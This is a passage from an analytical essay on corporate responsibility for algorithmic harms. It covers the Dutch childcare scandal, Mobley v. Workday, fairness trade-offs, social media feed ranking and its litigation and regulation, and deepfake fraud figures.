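Even if the ratio is low, the employer can defend the test by showing that it relates to the job and that the business needs it. The applicants can then argue that a less discriminatory alternative would have worked just as well.

Now suppose the employer lowers the cut-off to 60, and 80 men and 66 women pass. The ratio climbs to 0.825, so the employer satisfies the guideline with the same model and the same scores. The price is that its recruiters have 146 people to interview instead of 78. (Measured by rejections, the lower cut-off looks *worse*. Women used to fail 1.35 times as often as men, and now fail 1.7 times as often. Which ratio to watch is a choice too.)

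### Review and appeal in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state pays part of parents' childcare costs in advance. From 2013 the Tax and Customs Administration, which ran the scheme, used a risk model to pick out applications that might contain errors or fraud. The model gave applicants without Dutch nationality a higher risk score, as Amnesty International explained in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). The agency was the deployer, and it made most of the decisions that ruined people after the model had picked out their applications.

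An official reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand. The system did not show why a score was high, so the official knew little except that the application was supposed to be suspicious. Officials could stop payments while they investigated. If they found a mistake, even a small one such as an unpaid parental contribution, they often demanded the whole year's benefit back, which could add up to tens of thousands of euros over several years. They refused payment plans to parents they had classed as acting deliberately or with gross negligence.

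For a long time, appealing rarely helped parents. Some who asked for their files received pages of blacked-out text, and the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld the all-or-nothing repayments until October 2019. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that parents had suffered "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned the next month. In 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data.

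This was only partly an algorithm scandal, though people often describe it as one. Many of the families came to officials' attention through investigations of childminding agencies rather than through the model, and the repayment rule came from the way officials and judges read a statute. This supports premise 2. A biased score that led to a polite phone call would have been unjust, but it wouldn't have bankrupted anybody. The agency chose what would happen to families with high scores, and machine learning played no part in that choice.

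### *Mobley v. Workday*

The Dutch agency ran its own model, so it was clear which organisation was responsible for it. Employers, however, usually buy their hiring software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who suffers from anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used recruitment software from the American firm Workday and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. In February 2023 he sued Workday, but none of the employers, in a federal court in California.

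Workday has consistently said that its tools "do not make hiring decisions" and that its customers keep full control, as it told Fortune (2025). It also says it does not train the tools to use or identify race, age or disability. Dayton's BIN 1340 reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) that the plaintiffs allege Workday trains its AI on employers' existing workforces and so reproduces their biases, which Workday disputes. They add that Mobley's CV names Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which could reveal his race to the system even though applicants are never asked for it.

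#### The vendor as the employer's agent

American discrimination statutes apply to employers, and define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. An agent here is someone who acts on another's behalf, not an AI agent. In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024), Judge Rita Lin held that Workday could be such an agent if, as Mobley alleged, employers had given it the job of rejecting some candidates and advancing others. She wrote that the statutes do not distinguish between giving that job to software and giving it to a person.

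She contrasted this with a spreadsheet, which an employer could use to sort applicants by birth date and reject everyone over forty. The spreadsheet's maker would not be an agent, because its program would play no part in deciding whom to hire.

At the hearing, Lin had given Workday's lawyer a more extreme example, in which a vendor knowingly sells employers a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, and the employers don't know it does this. The lawyer conceded that an employer could be sued for intentional discrimination only if it knew. Lin concluded that without the agency theory, apparently nobody would be liable for a deliberate act of racism. Like the Munich judges in the Google case, she treated a possible responsibility gap as a reason to hold a company liable.

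She also limited the case by dismissing the claim that Workday intended to discriminate, because knowing that a policy has bad effects on a group is not the same as intending them. Mobley may revive that claim if he finds evidence of intent. She rejected a separate theory that Workday was an employment agency, since it does not go out and find workers. She ruled at a stage when a judge must assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true.

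#### From one applicant to thousands

On 16 May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to proceed provisionally as a *collective action*, a group suit that people must choose to join. It covers people aged 40 and over who have applied for jobs since September 2020 and whom Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened without recommending them. She reasoned in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) that all their cases share one question, whether the system has a disparate impact on people over forty. The standard of proof at this stage is low, and the only immediate effect is that applicants receive a notice inviting them to join.

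Workday objected that employers had used its software to reject 1.1 billion applications in that period. That figure includes every rejection, whether or not AI was involved, and Lin called it a rough estimate that ignored her limits on who could join. Commentators have since treated it as the size of the collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined so far.

#### The rulings of 2026

In March 2026 Lin held that job applicants, as well as employees, can bring age claims based on disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that applicants cannot (HR Dive, 2026), so this point is likely to be appealed.

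The ruling on 29 May matters more for premise 3. The plaintiffs wanted the results of Workday's own bias tests, which would be the most direct evidence of what the company knew. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused the request. Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, so attorney-client privilege protected the results. Workday had advertised its bias testing in an "AI Fact Sheet", but Beeler decided that mentioning the tests in public did not waive the privilege.

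Letting companies keep the results of their bias tests confidential is defensible, because a company that expects to hand over every bad result may stop testing. But it also lets a vendor reassure customers by pointing to its tests while withholding the results from the people it may have harmed. Maatman and his colleagues at the law firm Duane Morris advise companies to run their bias tests under the direction of lawyers so that they can withhold the results.

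Beeler also declined to make Workday produce its customers' data on applicants, because Workday has no right to demand the data from them. Some of the customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. But the plaintiffs won access to reports on the make-up of Workday's own staff, because Workday uses the same tools itself and the reports are relevant to what it knew. In an earlier dispute over evidence, the plaintiffs had asked for data on which groups the people in Workday's bias evaluations belonged to. Workday replied that "no such data exists", and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) accepted this.

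In June, Lin let claims under California law proceed, even for applicants who live outside the state, because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs the screening from its California headquarters. Law360 reported that a judge had called Workday's argument against this "odd" because it would apparently subject the company to the laws of all 50 states and of countries around the world. According to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, Lin also allowed a claim that the tools can infer illness from gaps in employment, and dismissed a new claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs raised it too late.

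The plaintiffs asked in September to sue as a class on race, sex, age and disability. Workday replied on 10 November with two filings, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises. Workday opposes the class and wants the age collective broken up, arguing that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the collective's 15,000 members. It says the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same rejections and silence whether employers had switched on one of the disputed features, as 112 had, or not, as was the case for nearly 500. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age and gave no opinion on causation.

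If the comparison of employers is accurate, it seriously weakens the plaintiffs' case, because it suggests people who blame the software may have faced an ordinary bad job market. But anecdotes from people who joined a lawsuit are poor evidence in either direction. The proper test would compare scores by age and race across many applicants, but Workday says the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages.

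| Question | Where it stands in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Can a vendor of hiring software be the employer's agent? | Lin has held that it can, if the facts are as the plaintiffs allege |
| Can job applicants sue over disparate impact by age? | Lin has held that they can; two appeals courts elsewhere disagree |
| Did Workday intend to discriminate? | Lin dismissed the claim for lack of factual allegations |
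| Did the AI score the people who joined? | Workday says there is no evidence for most of them |
| Do the tools disadvantage older, Black, female or disabled applicants? | The plaintiffs allege it, Workday denies it, and no court has made a finding |
| Can the plaintiffs sue as a group? | Provisionally for age; Lin will hear both sides on 9 March 2027 |

#### Doubts about the agency theory

The law firm Seyfarth questions whether most employers would say that they "delegate" rejections to the software. Evidence from recruiters could settle this factual question.

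The common law's control requirement is harder to meet. An agent must work subject to the control of the person it acts for, but an employer cannot inspect the rules inside Workday's software, let alone direct them. A critic could therefore argue that Workday is an independent contractor rather than an agent. Chang (2026) defends Lin's theory in *Algorithm as Agent*, an essay in the *Stanford Law Review Online*. He argues that a *right* of control is enough, even if nobody uses it, and that employers can switch off features, audit the results, override a score or cancel the contract.

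That answer is defensible, but it is in tension with Lin's reasoning. She thought Workday should be liable partly because its customers were not alleged to tightly control its tools, so suing them would not be enough. Chang's argument depends on the employer having enough control to make Workday its agent, whereas Lin's depends on that control being too limited for the employer's own liability to be enough. Both conditions can hold under the same contract, but the tension gives defendants room to argue.

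For tools that only recommend, Chang would look at how much weight recruiters give the recommendation. If they almost never override it, it works as a rejection and the vendor is an agent. This seems right from the applicant's side, but it makes the vendor's legal status depend on recruiters' habits, which vary between employers. Workday now argues that a court could judge agency only job by job. If Lin accepts that argument, the theory could survive but be of little use in a single case involving 15,000 people.

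Chang ends by writing that the "algorithm was always the agent". Lin did not hold that. In her order the agent is Workday, a company that can pay damages, and premise 4 is untouched. (How vendors and customers should share the bill in general is a separate question, which contracts between them partly settle.)

### The federal retreat

While the case went on, the US government largely stopped acting against this kind of discrimination. Chang lists the steps. In January 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces employment discrimination law, removed its 2023 guidance on AI in hiring from its website. In April President Trump issued Executive Order 14281, announcing a policy to "eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability in all contexts" and telling agencies to give low priority to enforcing it. In December the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact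 rules for organisations that receive federal money.

Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main employment discrimination law. The executive order cannot repeal that statute, and private plaintiffs can still sue under it. Workday argued that one of the precedents behind the age claim no longer held, because in 2024 the Supreme Court ended judges' traditional deference to agencies' readings of the law. Lin answered that the precedent had never depended on that deference. In October 2025, California moved in the opposite direction from the executive order, with regulations that define an employer's agent to include anyone who performs the employer's traditional functions through an automated system.

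The EEOC's retreat still hurts victims in practice. The agency can investigate an employer and demand records before anyone files a lawsuit, whereas Mobley and his fellow plaintiffs have spent years seeking data from Workday and its customers. The agency filed a brief supporting Mobley in 2024, but rejected applicants now depend mainly on private lawyers and on states willing to pursue such cases. European-style product liability would not fill the gap, because the EU's new directive does not treat discrimination by itself as compensable damage.

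### When measures of fairness conflict

Executive Order 14281 reflects an old objection that unequal results do not necessarily mean anyone did something wrong. The objection also has a mathematical version, which deserves more respect than the political one.

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had labelled 44.9 percent of Black people as higher risk, against 23.5 percent of white people. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a given score meant about the same probability of reoffending for both races. The two sides were using different measures of fairness, and each was roughly right by its own measure. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) and *Fair prediction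 with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) proved that such measures generally cannot all hold at once when the predicted outcome is more common in one group than in another, that is, when the groups have different *base rates*.

Suppose a city uses a model to check 1,000 benefit claims from each of two groups. In group A, 400 claims contain errors, and in group B, 200 do. For both groups, the model catches 75 percent of the faulty claims, and 75 percent of the claims it flags are faulty.

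- In group A it flags 400 claims, 300 rightly and 100 wrongly. The 100 wrong flags fall on 600 correct claims, a rate of 16.7 percent.
- In group B it flags 200 claims, 150 rightly and 50 wrongly. The 50 wrong flags fall on 800 correct claims, a rate of 6.25 percent.

An honest claimant in group A is more than two and a half times as likely to face an investigation. This is not a quirk of the numbers. Let *p* be the base rate, *d* the share of faulty claims that the model detects, and *v* the share of flags that are right. Then

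false-flag rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *d*.

If *d* and *v* are the same for both groups but *p* differs, the false-flag rates must also differ, unless the model detects nothing or never flags anyone wrongly. The city can equalise the false-flag rates by setting a stricter cut-off for group A, but then it will miss more of that group's faulty claims. According to the objection, some disparity is therefore unavoidable, and it makes no sense to hold a developer responsible for a mathematical necessity.

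Someone at the city still has to decide which disparity to accept. The theorem does not settle whether it matters more to protect honest claimants from wrongful investigation or to catch equal shares of the errors. It also does not account for what happens to a person after a wrong flag, since a letter asking for a missing payslip and a demand for a year's benefit both count as "false positives".

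The base rates depend partly on human choices. In the hospital study, Black patients were less likely to have high costs than equally ill white patients, so the difference between the groups depended on whether the developer predicted spending or sickness. Similarly, recorded fraud depends on whom inspectors chose to investigate.

Still, the objection is partly right. If every available option leaves some disparity, finding one does not by itself prove that anyone chose badly. Premise 2 still holds, because people made the trade-off, but blaming them also requires looking at the alternatives they had and the reasons they gave. This supports holding them accountable first, and liable once their reasons turn out to be poor.

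### Amsterdam's careful attempt

After the childcare scandal, every Dutch city had reason to know the dangers. Amsterdam still wanted a model, called Smart Check, to pick out welfare applications for closer review. Guo, Geiger and Braun followed the project in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025).

The city did most of what critics ask for. Its developers used a type of model that people can inspect, limited it to 15 characteristics, and left out nationality, gender, age and obvious stand-ins such as postcodes. They consulted outside experts and a council representing welfare recipients, which opposed the whole idea. When tests showed that the model wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than others, the developers reweighted the training data, which narrowed the gap.

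The city then tried Smart Check on real applications in 2023, and bias reappeared, this time against Dutch nationals and women, whom the model wrongly flagged more often. It also did no better than the city's caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating. Amsterdam dropped it that November.

The Amsterdam case is more awkward for the argument from present-day harm than that of the Dutch tax administration, where officials behaved badly. In Amsterdam, conscientious people took precautions and still got a biased system. A sceptic may conclude that these models are biased whatever choices people make.

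Supporters can reply that deploying the model was itself a choice, since the city looked at the pilot's results and decided not to deploy it. I think this reply works for premise 2.

The case is more mixed on premise 3. Before the pilot, nobody at the city could easily have predicted that correcting one bias would leave another, so blaming the developers for it would be harsh. After the pilot, the city knew about the remaining bias and could not have called it a surprise if it had gone on to use Smart Check on every applicant.

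Dropping the model did not make the decisions fair, either. The applications went back to caseworkers, whose past investigations had supplied the model's training data. The city is also responsible for the caseworkers' errors, which are harder to count than the model's because nobody has a caseworker review the same thousand files twice.

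## Recommendation systems: when a design choice counts as a defect

Unlike a hiring tool or a welfare model, which helps to decide something about a person, a recommendation system selects what a person sees, such as which video plays next on YouTube or which post comes first on Facebook. Other people usually made the videos and posts, so when a video or post does harm, the company can reply that it only passed the material on. Premise 2 therefore requires that promoting the material be a human choice, separate from the choices of the people who post and the people who watch.

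### How a feed is ranked

When someone opens X (formerly Twitter), the software gathers a few thousand candidate posts. For each post, a model estimates how likely this particular viewer is to like it, reply to it, share it, report it and so on. X's own description calls the final score a weighted combination of these predictions:

score = (weight for likes × probability of a like) + (weight for replies × probability of a reply) + …

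The posts with the highest scores go to the top of the feed. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's guide to the code that X released in August 2026, counts about sixty predictions. A like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, and a report to the moderators −234. Predicted viewing time adds 0.004 per second.

(Some users concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, since 234 / 0.5 = 468. That is a mistake, because the weights multiply predicted probabilities rather than counts of what people have done, and the predicted probability of a report is usually tiny.)

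The model learns the probabilities from users' past behaviour. The weights, on the other hand, are numbers that people at the company choose.

Suppose a viewer could see either a friend's holiday photograph or a post that calls the other party's voters traitors. The probabilities below are invented. The weights are from August 2026, except in the last column.

| Post | Like | Reply | Report | Score, reply weight 5 | Score, reply weight 3 |
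|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photograph | 20% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.127 | 0.107 |
| "Traitors" | 6% | 5% | 0.05% | 0.163 | 0.063 |

The insult ranks above the photograph when the reply weight is 5, but below it when the weight is 3. The order changes at about 4.1, with the same viewer, posts and predictions throughout. X also multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow by 0.75. If the viewer didn't follow the account that posted the insult, that discount alone would lower the insult's score to 0.122 and put the photograph first.

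X changes these weights often. Mick, a user who reads each release, reports in the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the weight for "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in December, in four steps. X has also written a rule to stop counting predicted replies for posts designed to attract them, though Mick could not confirm that the rule is active. Someone at the company had evidently noticed that a high reply weight rewards such posts.

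In a similar, earlier case, Facebook's ranking began in 2017 to give every emoji reaction, including the angry face, the weight of five likes. In 2019 the company's data scientists found that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or abuse. Facebook cut the angry face's weight to zero in September 2020. The case is good evidence for premise 3 as well as premise 2 during the time between the finding and the change, because the people who set the weight then had both control and knowledge.

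Outsiders can rarely check a recommendation system's design in full. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* describes Twitter's 2023 code as a standard engagement prediction algorithm of the kind most large platforms use. But the release left out the trained models and the data behind them, so readers could see how much weight Twitter gave a reply but couldn't work out which posts would benefit.

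### What engagement ranking promotes

Showing that a company chose its weights doesn't show that the choice hurt anyone. Most of the experiments are about one suspected harm, *affective polarisation*, or hostility towards supporters of the opposing party.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) studied 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. Each user rated, in random order, the first ten posts that Twitter's ranking would have shown them and the ten most recent posts from accounts they followed.

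The ranked posts expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and the difference was 0.75 among political posts alone. (A standard deviation measures how much ratings typically vary. Researchers usually call a difference of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.) Ranked posts also contained more hostility towards the other side, by 0.24, and left readers feeling worse about that side, by 0.17.

A company might defend a ranked feed as giving people what they want, but the evidence from Twitter is mixed. Its internal tests found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed, and the users Milli and colleagues surveyed liked that feed very slightly better as a whole. But when asked whether they wanted to see more posts like each one, those users rated the political posts in the ranked feed 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological feed.

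The researchers also simulated a feed made up of the posts that each user said they valued most. It was less angry and less partisan, mostly because it dropped posts by the other side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same, so some of the partisanship in a feed is there because people want it, even on reflection.

The audit measured reactions to single posts right after people read them. A field experiment on X in the summer of 2024 tested for longer-lasting effects. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of consenting users (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024; revised version published in *Science*, 2025). A language model identified political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity, support for political violence and opposition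 to bipartisanship. These posts made up about a tenth of an ordinary feed.

After three days of unchanged feeds, some participants spent a week seeing 91 percent fewer of these posts than a control group, and others saw 23 percent more. The 1,256 people who finished the study then rated their feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who had seen more were 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate these changes with roughly three years of the national trend.

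The effect is less certain than that comparison suggests. The 95 percent confidence interval for the warming runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero. Still, the two groups moved in opposite directions, as expected if the order of posts matters, and three quarters of participants hadn't noticed any change to their experience. The study is weaker evidence on whether X's ranking is worse than no ranking, because the control groups used X's ordinary feed.

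### Switching the algorithm off

The best-known evidence on the companies' side comes from Facebook and Instagram. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta, which owns both, replaced some users' ranked feeds with chronological ones. Those users spent less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of political content, but the researchers reported in 2023 that they had detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Nor did researchers detect one in companion experiments that removed reshared posts or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources.

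Removing the algorithm didn't reduce polarisation, possibly because the algorithm had already polarised users. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, a study of 4,965 American users over about seven weeks in 2023. They randomly assigned people to X's ranked or chronological feed, regardless of which they had been using before, so they could measure the effect of switching in each direction.

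Of the 1,206 people who began on the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked one moved towards conservative positions by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. People who switched from the ranked feed to the chronological one did not move back. The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the algorithm was turned off. Finding no effect when people leave a ranked feed is therefore weak evidence that the feed did not affect them in the first place.

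This helps to explain the Meta result, but it doesn't support the claim about polarisation. Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on affective polarisation in either direction, and none on life satisfaction. A change of opinion on Ukraine or immigration is evidence that the company has influence, but it is not clearly a harm, and people may object to that influence without having been injured.

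*Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) raises a more fundamental doubt about blaming the ranking. It simulated 500 users, each a language model with a personality based on American survey data, who could post, repost and follow one another. They sorted themselves into partisan camps, with about 92 of every 100 links falling within a group (an average score of −0.84 on an index where −1 means that all links do). A tenth of the users gathered 75 to 80 percent of the followers, and more partisan users had slightly more influence.

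Larooij and Törnberg emphasise that all this happened without a complex recommendation algorithm, but their simulation did include a simple one. Half of each ten-post timeline consisted of strangers' posts that had attracted many reposts, a rough imitation of engagement ranking. When they replaced those posts with recent ones in time order, the most-followed user had 56 followers on average instead of 203. But the partisan camps remained, and the link between extremity and influence became stronger. To the extent that software users resemble people, the simulation supports the companies on partisan sorting but counts against them on the concentration of attention.

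Together, these studies suggest that turning off the algorithm is a poor remedy for polarisation. They do not rule out the narrower complaint that a company ranked content by one set of weights when a better set was available. Courts consider roughly the same issue when they decide whether a product is defective.

### The safer-design test

Under a test that many American states use, a product's design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product unreasonably unsafe. For a power saw, the alternative might be a blade guard. The claimant has to show that the guard was feasible at an acceptable cost and would have prevented or reduced the injury.

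A claimant who objects to a feed would have to name the feature at fault, describe its replacement and then show the same things. (Whether an app is a "product" at all is disputed. If the claim is for negligence instead, meaning a failure to take reasonable care, a safer design that the company ignored can still be evidence of carelessness.)

The best evidence on feasibility is *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested five alternative ranking methods on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election, with 9,386 participants. One moved compassionate or well-reasoned posts up, a second did the same and moved insults and moral outrage down, and a third added posts from reliable news organisations. The other two replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes of the parties or that appealed to both sides.

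Taken together, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings for their own party and the other one by about 1.5 degrees on the 100-point scale. Participants spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. These figures weaken a company's defense that a gentler ranking would ruin its business. Academics achieved these results from outside the platforms, with a browser extension that worked only on desktop computers.

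Participants reported slightly worse experiences with the alternatives, mainly with the added news and the posts that challenged stereotypes. The version that moved insults down did not significantly worsen their experience and was one of the two that reduced polarisation most, so it would be the claimant's best candidate. Moving constructive posts up without demoting the hostile ones had no significant effect on polarisation.

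Where a feed places good material may matter more than how much of it the feed contains. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), whose authors include a Meta researcher, simulated 13,835 users. In the simulation, moving news to prominent positions raised engagement with news more than adding news or having celebrities endorse it did. The team compared only the added-news result with a study of real people, so the finding about position is still a prediction.

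The claimant's main difficulty is proving that the feed caused an injury the law recognizes. A person can't sue for becoming 1.5 degrees more hostile to Republicans. Lawsuits allege depression, self-harm and death, often among children, and Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being in their sample of adults. Their experiment shows that a different feed is feasible, but not that the existing one makes teenagers ill.

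### Section 230 and *Anderson v. TikTok*

For most of social media's history, such questions rarely reached a jury. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, no provider of an online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provided. If a user defames you on Facebook, you can sue the user but not Facebook. The rule lets a website host millions of posts without checking each one and remove some without becoming liable for the rest.

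It is much less clear whether Section 230 also covers *recommending* a post. In 2021 TikTok's For You feed showed Nylah Anderson, a ten-year-old in Pennsylvania, a video of the "Blackout Challenge", which encouraged people to choke themselves until they passed out. She tried it and died. A trial judge cited Section 230 in dismissing her mother's lawsuit, but in August 2024 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, revived most of it.

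The court relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, which the Supreme Court had decided the month before. In that case, technology companies had successfully argued that choosing and arranging other people's posts is their own expression, which the First Amendment protects. The Third Circuit concluded that TikTok's recommendations were therefore TikTok's own speech, and Section 230 protects a company only against liability for other people's speech. The judges noted that the feed had shown the girl the video without her searching for it, and suggested that they might have ruled differently if she had searched.

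The Third Circuit's reasoning closely resembles the Munich court's treatment of Google's AI Overviews, except that TikTok did not write the content it recommended. It also fits premise 2, because it separates the decision to promote the video from the decision to make it. But the court only allowed the mother to try to prove her case, and did not hold TikTok liable.

Other federal appeals courts read the statute differently. The Second Circuit in 2019 and the Fourth Circuit in 2025 treated arranging users' posts by algorithm as an ordinary part of publishing and held that Section 230 protects it. Their view has some force, because every feed must put something first, and if ordering posts removed the protection, little of it would remain. The Supreme Court could have settled the question in *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023 but decided the case on other grounds.

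*Anderson* also leaves the companies' free-speech defence intact and may strengthen it. If a feed is TikTok's own expression, the First Amendment limits a court's power to punish TikTok for it. The defence is strongest against the remedy that the experiments support. A judge who ordered X to rank attacks on politicians lower would be controlling political speech, and few people would want every government to have that power.

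The defence is less convincing for the kind of ranking in the two-post example. A weight of 5 on replies gives a joke and a slur the same boost if they attract the same number of replies, so it is hard to say what view the weight expresses. In *Moody*, the Supreme Court expressly left open the case of feeds that respond only to user behaviour. Autoplay, which starts the next video regardless of its content, hardly looks like an opinion.

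### The addiction trials

Lawyers for young users have taken advantage of this by suing over app features that hold attention, such as infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications, rather than over particular posts. The first such case to reach a jury, in Los Angeles, was a test case chosen from thousands. The plaintiff, a twenty-year-old woman, had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. She had also sued TikTok and Snap, which settled before the trial. The judge had rejected the product liability claims but allowed the negligence claims, and she told jurors not to hold the companies responsible for the content of users' posts.

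In March 2026 the jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent and had failed to warn of the danger. It awarded $6 million and assigned 70 percent of the responsibility to Meta and 30 percent to YouTube. Half of the award was punitive damages, which California allows only for malice, oppression or fraud, not for negligence alone.

The judge refused in June to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Both companies appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). No appeals court appears to have ruled by early December. Although $6 million is trivial for companies of this size, thousands of similar awards would be a significant expense.

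(In the same week a jury in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a case that the state had brought. That case mainly concerned what Meta had told the public about the safety of children on its platforms, so it says less about design.)

#### "She chose to use it"

Platforms have a serious defence when their users are adults, because users decide which accounts to follow and when to put the phone down. Milli and colleagues cite studies in which people mostly reached extremist YouTube channels through subscriptions and links from other sites. Researchers had earlier suspected that YouTube's recommendations led people to those channels step by step.

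The defence that users chose what they saw has two weaknesses. A company that ranks by predicted behaviour knows what users do, which can differ from what they say they want, as the low ratings for Twitter's political posts showed. The company also influences the choices it later points to. On X, people kept following activists the algorithm had shown them. The defence is weakest when the user is a nine-year-old, whom the law doesn't expect to judge risks as an adult would.

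#### "You can't show that it was us"

In Los Angeles, Meta blamed the plaintiff's difficulties on a turbulent home life, and YouTube said she had hardly used its short videos. Invented numbers illustrate the general problem. Suppose that 10 of every 100 teenagers become depressed without autoplay and 13 do with it. Autoplay then causes three extra cases per hundred, which would be a very large harm across a country. But if we pick one of the 13 depressed teenagers at random, the probability that autoplay caused the depression is only 3/13, or 23 percent.

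A claimant in a civil case has to show that her version is more likely than not. On these statistics alone, all 13 claimants would lose, and the company would pay nothing for the three cases it caused. Statistics alone would meet the standard only if the feature more than doubled the risk, and the feed experiments found no effect close to that size.

Real claimants can bring more than statistics, including medical records, evidence of how they used the app at the time, and the company's internal research. The test in California law is whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, so an unhappy home can also be a cause. The Los Angeles jury found that the conduct met this test. But its finding about one woman is poor evidence about anyone else, and the companies are right that it doesn't establish that their apps make children ill in general.

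### The European Union's approach

European regulators have less need to solve this problem. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their services, including risks from the design of their recommendation systems. The European Commission, which enforces these duties, can act without tracing any one person's illness to the feed. A small average effect matters more under this law than in court, because the same design reaches all of a platform's users.

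In February 2026 the Commission announced preliminary findings that TikTok's design breached the DSA. It thought constantly rewarding users with new videos could put them into "autopilot mode". Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, reports that TikTok risks a fine of up to 6 percent of its parent company's worldwide turnover. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". The findings are accusations, which the company may answer before the Commission decides.

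In July the Commission challenged features of Facebook and Instagram including infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations, according to MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026). On 6 November the EU told TikTok to change its For You feed because of a "rabbit hole effect", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). The Commission is therefore challenging ranking as well as scrolling, whereas the American plaintiffs have largely had to avoid challenging ranking.

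Not having to prove an individual injury makes enforcement easier, but it also removes a check on regulators. A regulator could make a company redesign a product that hundreds of millions of people enjoy to prevent a harm that turns out to be very small. The DSA's requirement for risk assessments is easier to defend than any particular redesign, because the companies can run large experiments that outsiders cannot. If Meta and TikTok had to test their feeds on consenting users and publish the results, the dispute over proof would be much easier to settle.

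The DSA requires these platforms to offer at least one feed that doesn't use a profile of the user. If X's users are typical, this may do little for people who have had the ranked feed for years, since they will keep following the accounts they found through it. The feed that the company chooses for new users to start with probably matters more.

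## Fraud: responsibility for a tool that a criminal misuses

If somebody clones a young man's voice and uses it to trick his grandmother out of $5,000, the fraudster is to blame. As in other cases of misuse, supporters of the argument from present-day harm must identify a bad choice that a company made before they can hold it responsible too.

### The Arup theft and the official figures

In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the firm's chief financial officer. He suspected a scam but stopped worrying when he joined a video conference with people who looked and sounded like the finance chief and several colleagues. All the other participants were deepfakes, which Hong Kong police said the criminals had made in advance from public recordings of the real people. The employee made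 15 transfers to five local bank accounts, totalling HK$200 million (about $25 million).

Thefts on that scale are rare. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received just over a million complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion, according to its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Of these, 22,364 complaints mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, which is 2.2 percent of all complaints and 4.3 percent of all losses. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses. Frauds like the one at Arup, in which criminals pose as a company's executives or suppliers, accounted for only 135 AI-related complaints and $30 million in losses. Scams that used the cloned voice of a relative in distress cost victims a little over $5 million.

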